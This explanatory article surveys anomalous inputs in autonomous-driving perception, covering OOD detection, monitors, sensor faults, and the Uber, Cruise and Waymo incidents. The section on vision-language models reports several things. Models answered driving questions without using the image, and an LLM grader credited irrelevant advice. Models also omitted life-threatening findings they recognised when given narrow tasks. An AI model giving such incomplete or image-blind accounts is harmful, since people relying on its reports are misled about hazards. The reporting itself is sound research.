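# Outliers and anomalous inputs in machine-learning perception: screening data, testing components and known failures

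## What counts as an anomaly, and what is a safe response to one?

Machine-learning perception uses trained models to turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Self-driving cars rely on it to find other road users, and similar components can locate a runway for a landing aircraft or detect disease in a medical scan. Engineers train these components on examples instead of writing their rules by hand, and no set of examples includes everything that can appear on a road. An anomaly is any sample or input that departs from what the engineers built and trained the component to handle, such as a view through a muddy lens or an animal that is not on the model's list of objects. Anomalies are a safety problem because a model will usually still return an answer, often with high confidence.

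### From sensor to steering

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Perception is part of the "understand" stage and converts sensor data into objects and positions. Planning software uses these to predict what may happen next and choose a course of action. Low-level controllers then steer and brake.

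*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) compares the weaknesses of the usual sensors. Cameras are cheap and show the most detail, but they are sensitive to light and weather and can only estimate distance from geometry. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points, which becomes sparser in fog and rain. Radar measures range and speed with radio waves and works well in darkness and bad weather, although reflections can produce "ghost" objects. An on-board computer gathers each sensor's data into time-stamped frames and converts them to the car's own coordinates.

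Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a working pipeline of this kind, in which a single learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects for later stages. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, but Waymo says this design alone does not meet its safety bar. An end-to-end network does not have to produce a list of objects, so a safety check has less to inspect between the sensor data and the steering command.

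To train a perception model, engineers show it labelled data (inputs paired with the right answers) and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. They keep other labelled data back as test data, to measure how often the finished model is right on inputs it has not seen. Separating the data takes some care. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a runway detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and checked it during development on 1,458 images of five different runways. If they had split the images at random, near-identical views of the same runway would have appeared in both sets and made the detector look more accurate than it was.

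A classifier computes one score per class. A standard formula, softmax, then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for "car", "truck" and "bus" become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The largest commonly serves as the model's confidence value. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn against reading 0.867 as an 87% chance of being right, since softmax only rescales scores and its results are often overconfident. An object detector outputs a box around each object with a class label and a confidence value, and the system drops every detection below a set threshold (0.695 in the runway detector).

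### Four kinds of anomaly

The first kind is corrupted data, which looks different but has the same correct answer. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), researchers from Alibaba Group and two Chinese universities report that on a rainy day, the lidar of a commercial driving system returned almost no points from a black car, while the white car beside it looked normal. The black car's correct label and position were unchanged. Corruptions can also start inside the sensor. Possenti and colleagues list dead pixels, ageing laser diodes and calibration that drifts with vibration. They consider gradual drift especially insidious because the system keeps running while its sensors' readings slowly diverge.

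A known object can also appear in an unusual state. On 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on a highway in Taiwan, and a Tesla reportedly running on Autopilot drove straight into it. The AI Incident Database records the crash as *Tesla on Autopilot Crashed into Flipped Truck on Taiwan Highway*. Road-perception models normally learn to recognise trucks, but few training images are likely to show one lying across two lanes with its roof towards the traffic.

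A novel object belongs to none of the classes that the model was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street images, that is given an image of a dog crossing the road. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so any label the model assigns to those pixels is wrong, however good the camera is.

Finally, an input can be invalid because it is missing or out of date. The Alibaba researchers found that a sensor's data can freeze on one frame, in rare cases for more than a minute. Possenti and colleagues list "silent failures", in which a crashed driver or communication link stops the data. A frozen frame is dangerous because the image may look normal. The model can label every object in it correctly, but the labels no longer describe the road because the traffic has moved on. Timing checks and comparisons between successive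 frames can expose the fault.

The same irregularities occur in stored data, where they are usually called outliers. An outlier is a sample that lies far from the rest of the dataset, either because it is wrong (a car labelled as a tree) or because it is rare. These terms are used loosely, however. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection, out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition as five branches of one problem.

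### Anomalous compared with what?

All of these terms depend on some idea of what is normal. In machine learning, normal means the training distribution, which is roughly the kinds of inputs the training data were drawn from and how often each occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside that distribution.

Researchers divide such departures into two types. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their relationship to the correct labels stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the probability p(y|x) of a label given an input does not. Under semantic shift, the content changes, most obviously when a new class appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, and an input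 can shift along both at once. For example, an unfamiliar obstacle in fog is new in both content and appearance.

Researchers define semantic shift differently. Ferreira and colleagues use the term for cases such as the overturned truck, or people in winter coats seen by a pedestrian detector trained in summer, and call new classes novelty. Dario and colleagues use it for both unusual attributes and new classes. The narrower usage has a practical point, because noise removal or a backup sensor may compensate for a corrupted image, but neither makes an overturned truck look like the trucks in the training data.

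Older taxonomies listed examples of anomalies without saying what they were anomalous relative to. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) orders its cases by how hard they are to detect, from dead pixels through changes of weather or location to a tree in the middle of the street, a demonstration, and finally patterns that emerge only over a sequence of images. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists ignore what the model was trained on. They point out that one earlier work counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet BMW's and Daimler's conditionally automated systems drove themselves only in traffic jams. They instead call an input a corner case when the joint probability of the input and its label is close to zero under the training data, so fog stops being a corner case once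 the training set includes it.

This definition is cleaner, and it explains why the same scene can be routine for one car and anomalous for another. But it measures only what the training data covered, and a model may have trained on foggy images and still perform badly in fog.

### Three regions that only partly overlap

Imagine a map on which every point is an image that the camera could deliver. Three outlines on this map matter for safety.

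One boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the written conditions under which the system should work, such as roads, weather and speeds. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, these include clear daylight, a runway in full view and a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles. The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, holds only inside the ODD. Another boundary is the training distribution, which should cover the whole ODD but rarely does. It can also include data from outside the ODD. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset, about 64%, met the ODD's limits on position and angle, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest.

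The remaining outline is the model scope, a term from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. It encloses the inputs for which the model gives the correct output:

D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here X is the set of all inputs, f(x) is the model's output for input x, and Ω(x) is the true answer. On the map, the model scope covers most of the training distribution, extends beyond it in places, and has many small holes.

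Hodge and colleagues illustrate these regions with traffic signs. For a car developed for European roads, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign with few training images lies inside the ODD, in a part that the data barely cover. The model may still misclassify a third sign that is well represented in the data, because it failed to learn that sign under the training settings that gave the best overall score. This last case is an in-distribution error, a wrong output on an input that resembles the training data.

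A classifier can recognise some unusual images correctly and still fail on ordinary ones. Guérin and colleagues artificially brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave them to a standard classifier. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. Even at the highest setting, the classifier recognised one image of a cat, although it misclassified an unaltered image of a frog. It also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images on which it had trained. A monitor that rejected every unusual image would have rejected the cat and accepted the frog. Rejecting unusual inputs and rejecting misclassified ones lead to the same decisions only for novel objects, because a model without the right class cannot be correct.

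Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should detect when an input falls outside the model scope, and that falling outside the training distribution is a proxy for this. The argument is persuasive, partly because the proxy is so vague. Nobody can say, for example, at which brightness an image leaves the distribution. The model scope is sharply defined, but checking whether an input lies inside it requires the true answer, which a car on the road does not have. The scope also changes whenever engineers retrain the model, and for object detection it depends on what they accept as correct. Dario and colleagues required the overlap between the predicted box and the true box to be at least 70% of their combined area, while many applications require only 50%.

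### When is a response safe?

A component responds safely to an anomaly if its output is still correct. It also responds safely if it, or a check attached to it, flags the output as unreliable in time and the system's reaction creates no new hazard.

The check is called a monitor. It runs while the system operates and accepts or rejects the component's output. The system's fallback is what it does after a rejection, such as using another sensor, slowing down or stopping. Warning in time is demanding, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second and a correct warning that comes one second late may be useless. Ferreira and colleagues note that most research on monitoring covers how to raise a warning but not how to react to it. They point out that handing control back to a human driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe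 on a highway.

Not every wrong output is dangerous. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives, while missing a pedestrian can be fatal. But a car that braked hard for every object its laser sensor detected would hardly be usable. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost measure the trade-off between safety and usability.

Engineers can work towards safe responses before the system runs or while it runs. Safety engineering distinguishes faults, errors and failures. Possenti and colleagues, following the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, define a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of the intended behaviour. For example, gaps in the training data (a fault) might cause a car to miss a pedestrian (an error) and not brake (a failure). In fault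 prevention, engineers correct labels and collect missing scenes. Some faults will remain, so in fault tolerance they use monitors and fallbacks at run time to try to stop those faults from leading to failures.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that prevention will often not be enough for learned perception. Such a model has no complete specification to check it against, its workings are hard to trace, and nobody can test every image that its operational design domain (ODD) allows. Monitoring can also help with prevention, since engineers can label the frames that a monitor rejects and use them to retrain the model.

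### Counting hits and false alarms

Most monitors use a detector score, a number for how anomalous an input seems, and reject every input that scores above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that the monitor rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

Suppose three anomalies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three anomalies with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also rejects one normal input. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.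 Here the anomaly scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unsuitable for a car. Papers often report the detection rate at the threshold where 95% of normal inputs pass, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. If one frame in a thousand is anomalous and the monitor catches 95% of those, fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

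The result also depends on whether the evaluators count OOD inputs or wrong outputs as anomalies, even if they compute the same statistics on the same images. Guérin and colleagues recommend counting wrong outputs. By that definition, the detector raises a false alarm if it rejects the brightened cat, which was classified correctly, and misses an anomaly if it accepts the ordinary frog, which was classified incorrectly.

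## Why do perception models go wrong on anomalous inputs?

An anomalous input leads to a wrong output only if it meets a weakness in the model or in the software around it. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch give the example of a model that was never trained on a certain kind of stop sign. The gap does no harm until the car meets such a sign. The model may then misread it and the car may drive on, although the car will still stop if the model confuses the sign with another that also requires stopping. They warn that very different triggers can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. For example, a car might miss a pedestrian because of fog, an unusual costume or a delayed message, and more training images would not fix the delay.

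### High confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence value shows only how strongly it favors one known class over the others. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each class's score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 for "car", "truck" and "bus" become 7.39, 1 and 1, so "car" receives 79%. The three shares always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". If a picture of a dog produces the same scores, the classifier still labels it "car" with 79% confidence.

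Multiplying the same scores by five gives 10, 0 and 0, which raises the confidence in "car" above 99.9% without changing the ranking of the classes. So if a model's scores grow as inputs move away from the training data, its confidence will grow too.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common type of network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds. The network therefore divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of class k follows a linear formula:

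f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the input, v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. Now multiply x by a growing factor α, which moves the input outwards along a straight line. The line cannot leave a region and later return to it, because each region is convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From there on, the lead of class k over class j is

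α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x therefore outscores every other class by a margin that grows without limit, and softmax converts this margin into a confidence that approaches 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is true of practically any trained network. With temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, confidence still approaches 100%, but more slowly as α grows.

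Softmax does not by itself make a model overconfident on anomalous inputs. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples. Far from those examples, all scores shrink towards zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no camera image can be infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem does not apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of about eight. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of the images.

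They also trained a second network to give low confidence on noise, including whichever nearby variation of each noise image produced the highest confidence. The table compares the two networks' average confidence, which can't be lower than 10% with ten classes.

| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Standard training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
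| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers after standard training, but only 12% after training with noise. Training with noise did not reduce accuracy, but it made no difference for the CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images in style. Unfamiliar objects beside a road are the most important anomalies to detect in driving, and they are more like those photographs than like noise, so training with noise helps least with them.

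### Unknown objects become background

An object detector can fail by having too little confidence rather than too much. It computes scores for the known classes at many positions in the image. During training, any area without a labelled box normally counts as background. If a dog or a fallen ladder appears in the training images without a label, the detector learns to give such objects low scores. On the road, their scores stay below the detector's threshold, so the planning software receives the same list of objects as it would for an empty lane.

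If the unknown object resembles a known class, the detector may report it as that class. This can be safer than missing the object, since a car may brake for a dog labelled "pedestrian" but not for an undetected one. Ferreira and colleagues point out that, in either case, the system's recovery should not depend on the model producing a better output.

Detectors also miss the kinds of object they were trained to detect. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call these misses "silent failures" in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, with 10,777 people marked by annotators. The detector found 64.3% of the people and missed more than 3,800. COCO contains many small and partly hidden people and is not a set of road scenes, so this is not the rate at which a car would miss pedestrians. In either setting,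 though, a missed person has no box or confidence value, so a monitor that checks only the reported boxes cannot find the error.

### Missing and misleading cues

Training finds patterns in the sensor data that go with each label, such as the outline of a person or the cluster of lidar points on a car. Corruptions can remove these patterns. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of a camera image and thins out the lidar points. Raindrops on a lens cover part of the scene, and Possenti and colleagues note that dirt on a radar's cover weakens the radar's signal. If too little of the pattern remains, the model fails to detect the object.

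Other corruptions look like a real pattern. An ageing light detector in a car's own lidar can produce false points, as can pulses from another car's lidar. Like the radar's ghost objects, these points tend to cause unnecessary braking, and making a model more sensitive to cope with fog could make it react to them more often.

A perception model can fail on an image even when the damage looks minor to a person. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including ones that people would never use, and a small change can disrupt such a pattern. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness and give the example of an adversarial patch, a printed design that an attacker places in the scene to make a detector overlook a stop sign.

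### Bad values and old frames

The ordinary software that carries data to the model and passes on its results also has weaknesses. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes five years of tests on 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries. The testing tool intercepted messages between the parts of a running system and replaced selected values with exceptional ones. One such value is "not a number" (NaN), which a computer stores when a calculation such as 0/0 has no answer.

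The team analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. One bad value in one field of one message was enough to trigger 42% of them, and another 22% needed several bad fields in a single message. About 69% of the bugs made a program crash or stop responding, which other software can detect. In one system with written safety rules, however, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without any crash or hang.

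One robot kept accelerating when its measured speed was NaN, because any comparison with NaN counts as false and the check for speeds above the limit never triggered. A robotic vehicle exceeded its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared the negative speed with the limit without removing the minus sign. Bad values can also persist after the message that contained them. Any calculation with NaN gives NaN again, and a filter that combines successive readings can keep a false value after the sensor has recovered.

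The team judged that simple checks on individual values would have prevented 58 of the bugs. Checking that related values agree, for example that an image's stated size equals its width times its height, would have prevented another 40. Both kinds of check would have missed only 14. The results show that a perception system can become dangerous without any error in its learned model. However, they are old, most of the systems were at the laboratory or prototype stage, and the testers inserted the bad values on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how often such faults occur in today's cars.

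Old data can pass all of these checks because every value in it is valid. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) demonstrates this in simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The attack stored recent lidar data and sent it again with a new timestamp, just before the next genuine message was due. The outdated points repeatedly replaced the fresh ones, and Autoware failed to detect an obstacle. A bug in the lidar's driver software could have a similar effect if it recorded the time of sending instead of the time of measurement. For a car travelling at 100 km/h, a measurement half a second old makes a stationary obstacle ahead appear about 14 metres too far away.

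### Flickering detections

Many detectors process each frame separately, so a slight change in light or viewing angle can move an object's confidence score across the detection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.695, as in the runway detector, and an object scores 0.71, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.67 in successive frames. The detector reports the object in the first and third frames and misses it in the second and fourth, although the scores differ by at most 0.04.

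Missed detections and changing labels cause errors in tracking and prediction. A tracker links the detections of an object over time to work out its speed and direction. If a gap in detections makes the tracker lose the object, the next detection starts a new track with no history, and the system must estimate the speed again. A change of label can be just as disruptive, because prediction software often uses different motion models for pedestrians and cyclists. A person whose label alternates between the two may have a different predicted path in every frame.

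Engineers can make the tracker bridge short gaps in detection, but it will then also keep ghost objects for longer. They can instead require several detections in a row before the car reacts. At ten frames a second, waiting for three detections delays the reaction by at least 0.2 seconds, and the object in the example would never be detected three times in a row. Abrecht and colleagues also mention sensor fusion as a remedy for unstable predictions, since one sensor may still detect an object that another has briefly lost.

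### Sensors that fail together

Fusion is most useful when the sensors fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object only once in 10,000 cases. But suppose it is foggy 1% of the time and each sensor misses half of all objects in fog. Then both miss the same object in a quarter of foggy cases, or one in 400 cases overall. Each sensor may still miss only 1% of objects overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

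Besides fog, shared causes of sensor faults include heat, which Possenti and colleagues say can deform a sensor's parts and shift its calibration. One sensor can also damage another, as when a lidar's laser permanently destroys camera pixels. Possenti and colleagues call simultaneous faults that interact "synergistic faults" and find that earlier research considered them only marginally.

When a network combines data from several sensors, a fault in one can also affect the combined result. Many designs convert camera and lidar data into a shared bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings and detect objects in that map. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), such systems perform substantially worse when the data from one sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy. This is probably because the combined map then differs from the maps the network was trained on, even if the other sensor works perfectly.

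A second sensor may also contribute less than it seems to. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that camera faults did less harm than lidar faults, because fusion methods rely mainly on lidar. This reliance limits the harm when a camera fails, but it is a problem with a black car in the rain, which the camera may show clearly but the lidar hardly registers. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that faults injected into the camera or lidar data could cause safety violations in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, even though it fuses the two.

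Some newer designs are much less fragile. *DepthFusion* (2025) tested a camera-lidar detector under simulated bad weather, data loss and misaligned sensors. Its mean average precision, a standard score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell from 69.8% to 63.1% on average. The loss was less than three points in bad weather, and smaller than that of earlier methods for every kind of corruption, so the sharp declines reported elsewhere are partly due to design. The drop under a particular fault can still be much worse than the average. A fusion network may also compensate for a bad sensor without identifying it, as Possenti and colleagues observe, and the car may then continue with no working backup.

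### Do vision-language models escape these failures?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. Developers train these models on huge collections of data from the internet, and the models' answers are not limited to a fixed list of classes. Such a model could therefore describe an overturned truck or a dog on the road where a conventional detector might report nothing. But it still depends on the same sensors, and it can write a plausible answer without using the image.

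Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 models questions about road scenes, such as whether a particular car was turning or which action would be safe. The benchmark contains 20,498 question-answer pairs and 17 settings: clean images, 15 types of corruption and a completely black image. The table shows some of the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the movement of nearby objects. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%. People scored 93.3% on clean images.

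| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did no worse without a picture. The questions named the camera and gave the object's coordinates, which a model could use to guess how the object was likely to be moving. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with a black image. Another language model graded those answers and evidently gave credit for sensible driving advice unrelated to the scene.

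GPT-4o's perception score was 35.4 out of 100 on clean images and 35.3 on corrupted ones. This stability does not necessarily show robustness, because a model that can reach its score without the image will also seem unaffected by fog. The human participants did need the images, and their score on questions about the car's own behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the images were corrupted.

The models could often recognise a corruption if the question drew attention to it. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the snow in their question, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 32 points and GPT-4o's by eight, and the team noticed more expressions of uncertainty in the answers. Some of this drop may be due to appropriate caution, since a multiple-choice test counts declining to answer as an error. But recognising a corruption did not always change a model's answer. A small version of LLaVA-1.5 identified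 motion corruptions correctly 71% of the time but kept answering "Going ahead" whatever the image showed.

DriveBench is strong evidence that a model can score well without using the image. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because the 12 models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier. Results varied widely even among those 12. The larger Qwen2-VL, for example, lost more than half of its accuracy when the image was black, so it must have been using the image.

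A model can also recognise a hazard but leave it out of its answer. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) studied this mainly in medicine. Shin generated 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models almost always reported the second one. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

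The effect was weaker in 36 driving cases. When asked about the vehicle ahead, the models still mentioned another hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases, but this fell to 8% to 33% when they were told to report only that vehicle. These cases were also written descriptions, so the models did not have to find the hazard in a camera image. In a separate test that used images, Shin placed a star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star during this task, but mentioned it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything.

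Shin responds to the objection that a model told to report only one thing is simply following instructions, arguing that people also overlook things because of their assigned task. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla. This response is less convincing for the strict instruction than for the request for a detailed assessment, which did not forbid other findings. In a repeat of that test, GPT-4o completed the nodule assessment in 88% of cases, so an evaluation of that task alone would have rated it highly, but it omitted the dangerous finding in 80%.

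Newer and larger models differed in their behavior. In 24 of the radiology cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding under either narrow instruction, although many of its answers were empty and not counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction explicitly forbade it. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weight obedience against safety warnings in training, but outsiders cannot check this.

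A second model that reviewed the first one's report recovered every omitted finding in these 24 cases. Asking an open question from the start also worked, but the answers averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 189 for answers to a single narrow question. The longer answers may take too long to generate in a moving car.

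## What have accidents and recalls shown?

Investigations and recalls show which weaknesses have led to dangerous behaviour on the road. In the United States, three authorities produce most of this record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and names a probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, and manufacturers must file a description of any safety defect they find with the agency. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and suspends permits for driverless cars. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, since the company owns the cars and can install it remotely.

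NTSB investigators can use a car's logs to reconstruct a crash to within a fraction of a second. Recall filings, which manufacturers write, are only a few pages long. They describe what the car did but often leave open whether perception or planning was at fault.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. A hard stop from that speed takes around three seconds.

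The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it reclassified her as "bicycle", then "unknown", then "bicycle" again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it could assign that class only to people near a crosswalk.

Each time the label changed, the software also ignored all the positions it had recorded for her under previous labels. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as stationary, or as moving along the neighbouring lane.

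With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that the "bicycle" was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around it. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre, because false alarms had been causing unnecessary hard braking. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

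The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber later removed the pause, began keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

The software first failed to recognise the object correctly, but this error need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid any object in its path, whatever its class. The repeated relabelling was also a usable sign of doubt several seconds before the impact, but the software did not slow the car in response.

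### A harmful manoeuvre after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres.

In its November 2023 recall filing, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and had therefore commanded the car to leave the traffic lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected them while the car was stationary but did not classify or track them.

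Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision because it clears the lane. Here, it seemed appropriate because the system had misinterpreted the scene, and the maneuver relied on that same misinterpretation. Cruise changed the software to keep the car stationary after such a collision.

The case is also a reason to be cautious about companies' own accounts. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging.

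### One anomaly, many cars

Robotaxis in the same fleet run the same software, so an anomaly that one of them misjudges can cause others to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was injured. Waymo had updated its fleet by mid-January 2024 and issued a recall in February. According to Waymo, the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup's orientation did not match the tow truck's. Both vehicles belonged to familiar classes, but the software failed to predict where they would go.

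A much larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company reported three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many cars did this at once that a backlog formed. Some stood still long enough to add to the congestion.

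In this case, the cars recognised the anomaly and avoided a collision by stopping, but remote staff could not keep up with their requests. Suppose staff can answer 30 requests a minute and the cars send 40. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front. A fleet that can handle one broken traffic light can therefore block streets when hundreds fail together. Tests that present anomalies to one car at a time would not reveal this problem. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation.

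### Did Waymo's school-bus fix work?

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the bus's side. In September 2025 a Waymo car passed such a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo's cars were by then covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred. At that mileage, a mistake that a car makes once in ten million miles will happen in the fleet about every five weeks.

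Waymo gave an unusually specific cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars yielded to the buses, but Waymo had also designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A waiting car could then calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to make room. The fault was therefore in prediction and planning. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and it installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025.

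The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more incidents than that. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, cites a letter from the district that listed 19 illegal passings. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of these happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it was dealing with the problem. Some cars had not yet received the fix, so these five alone would not show that it had failed. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three passings after 17 November, when every car had the new software.

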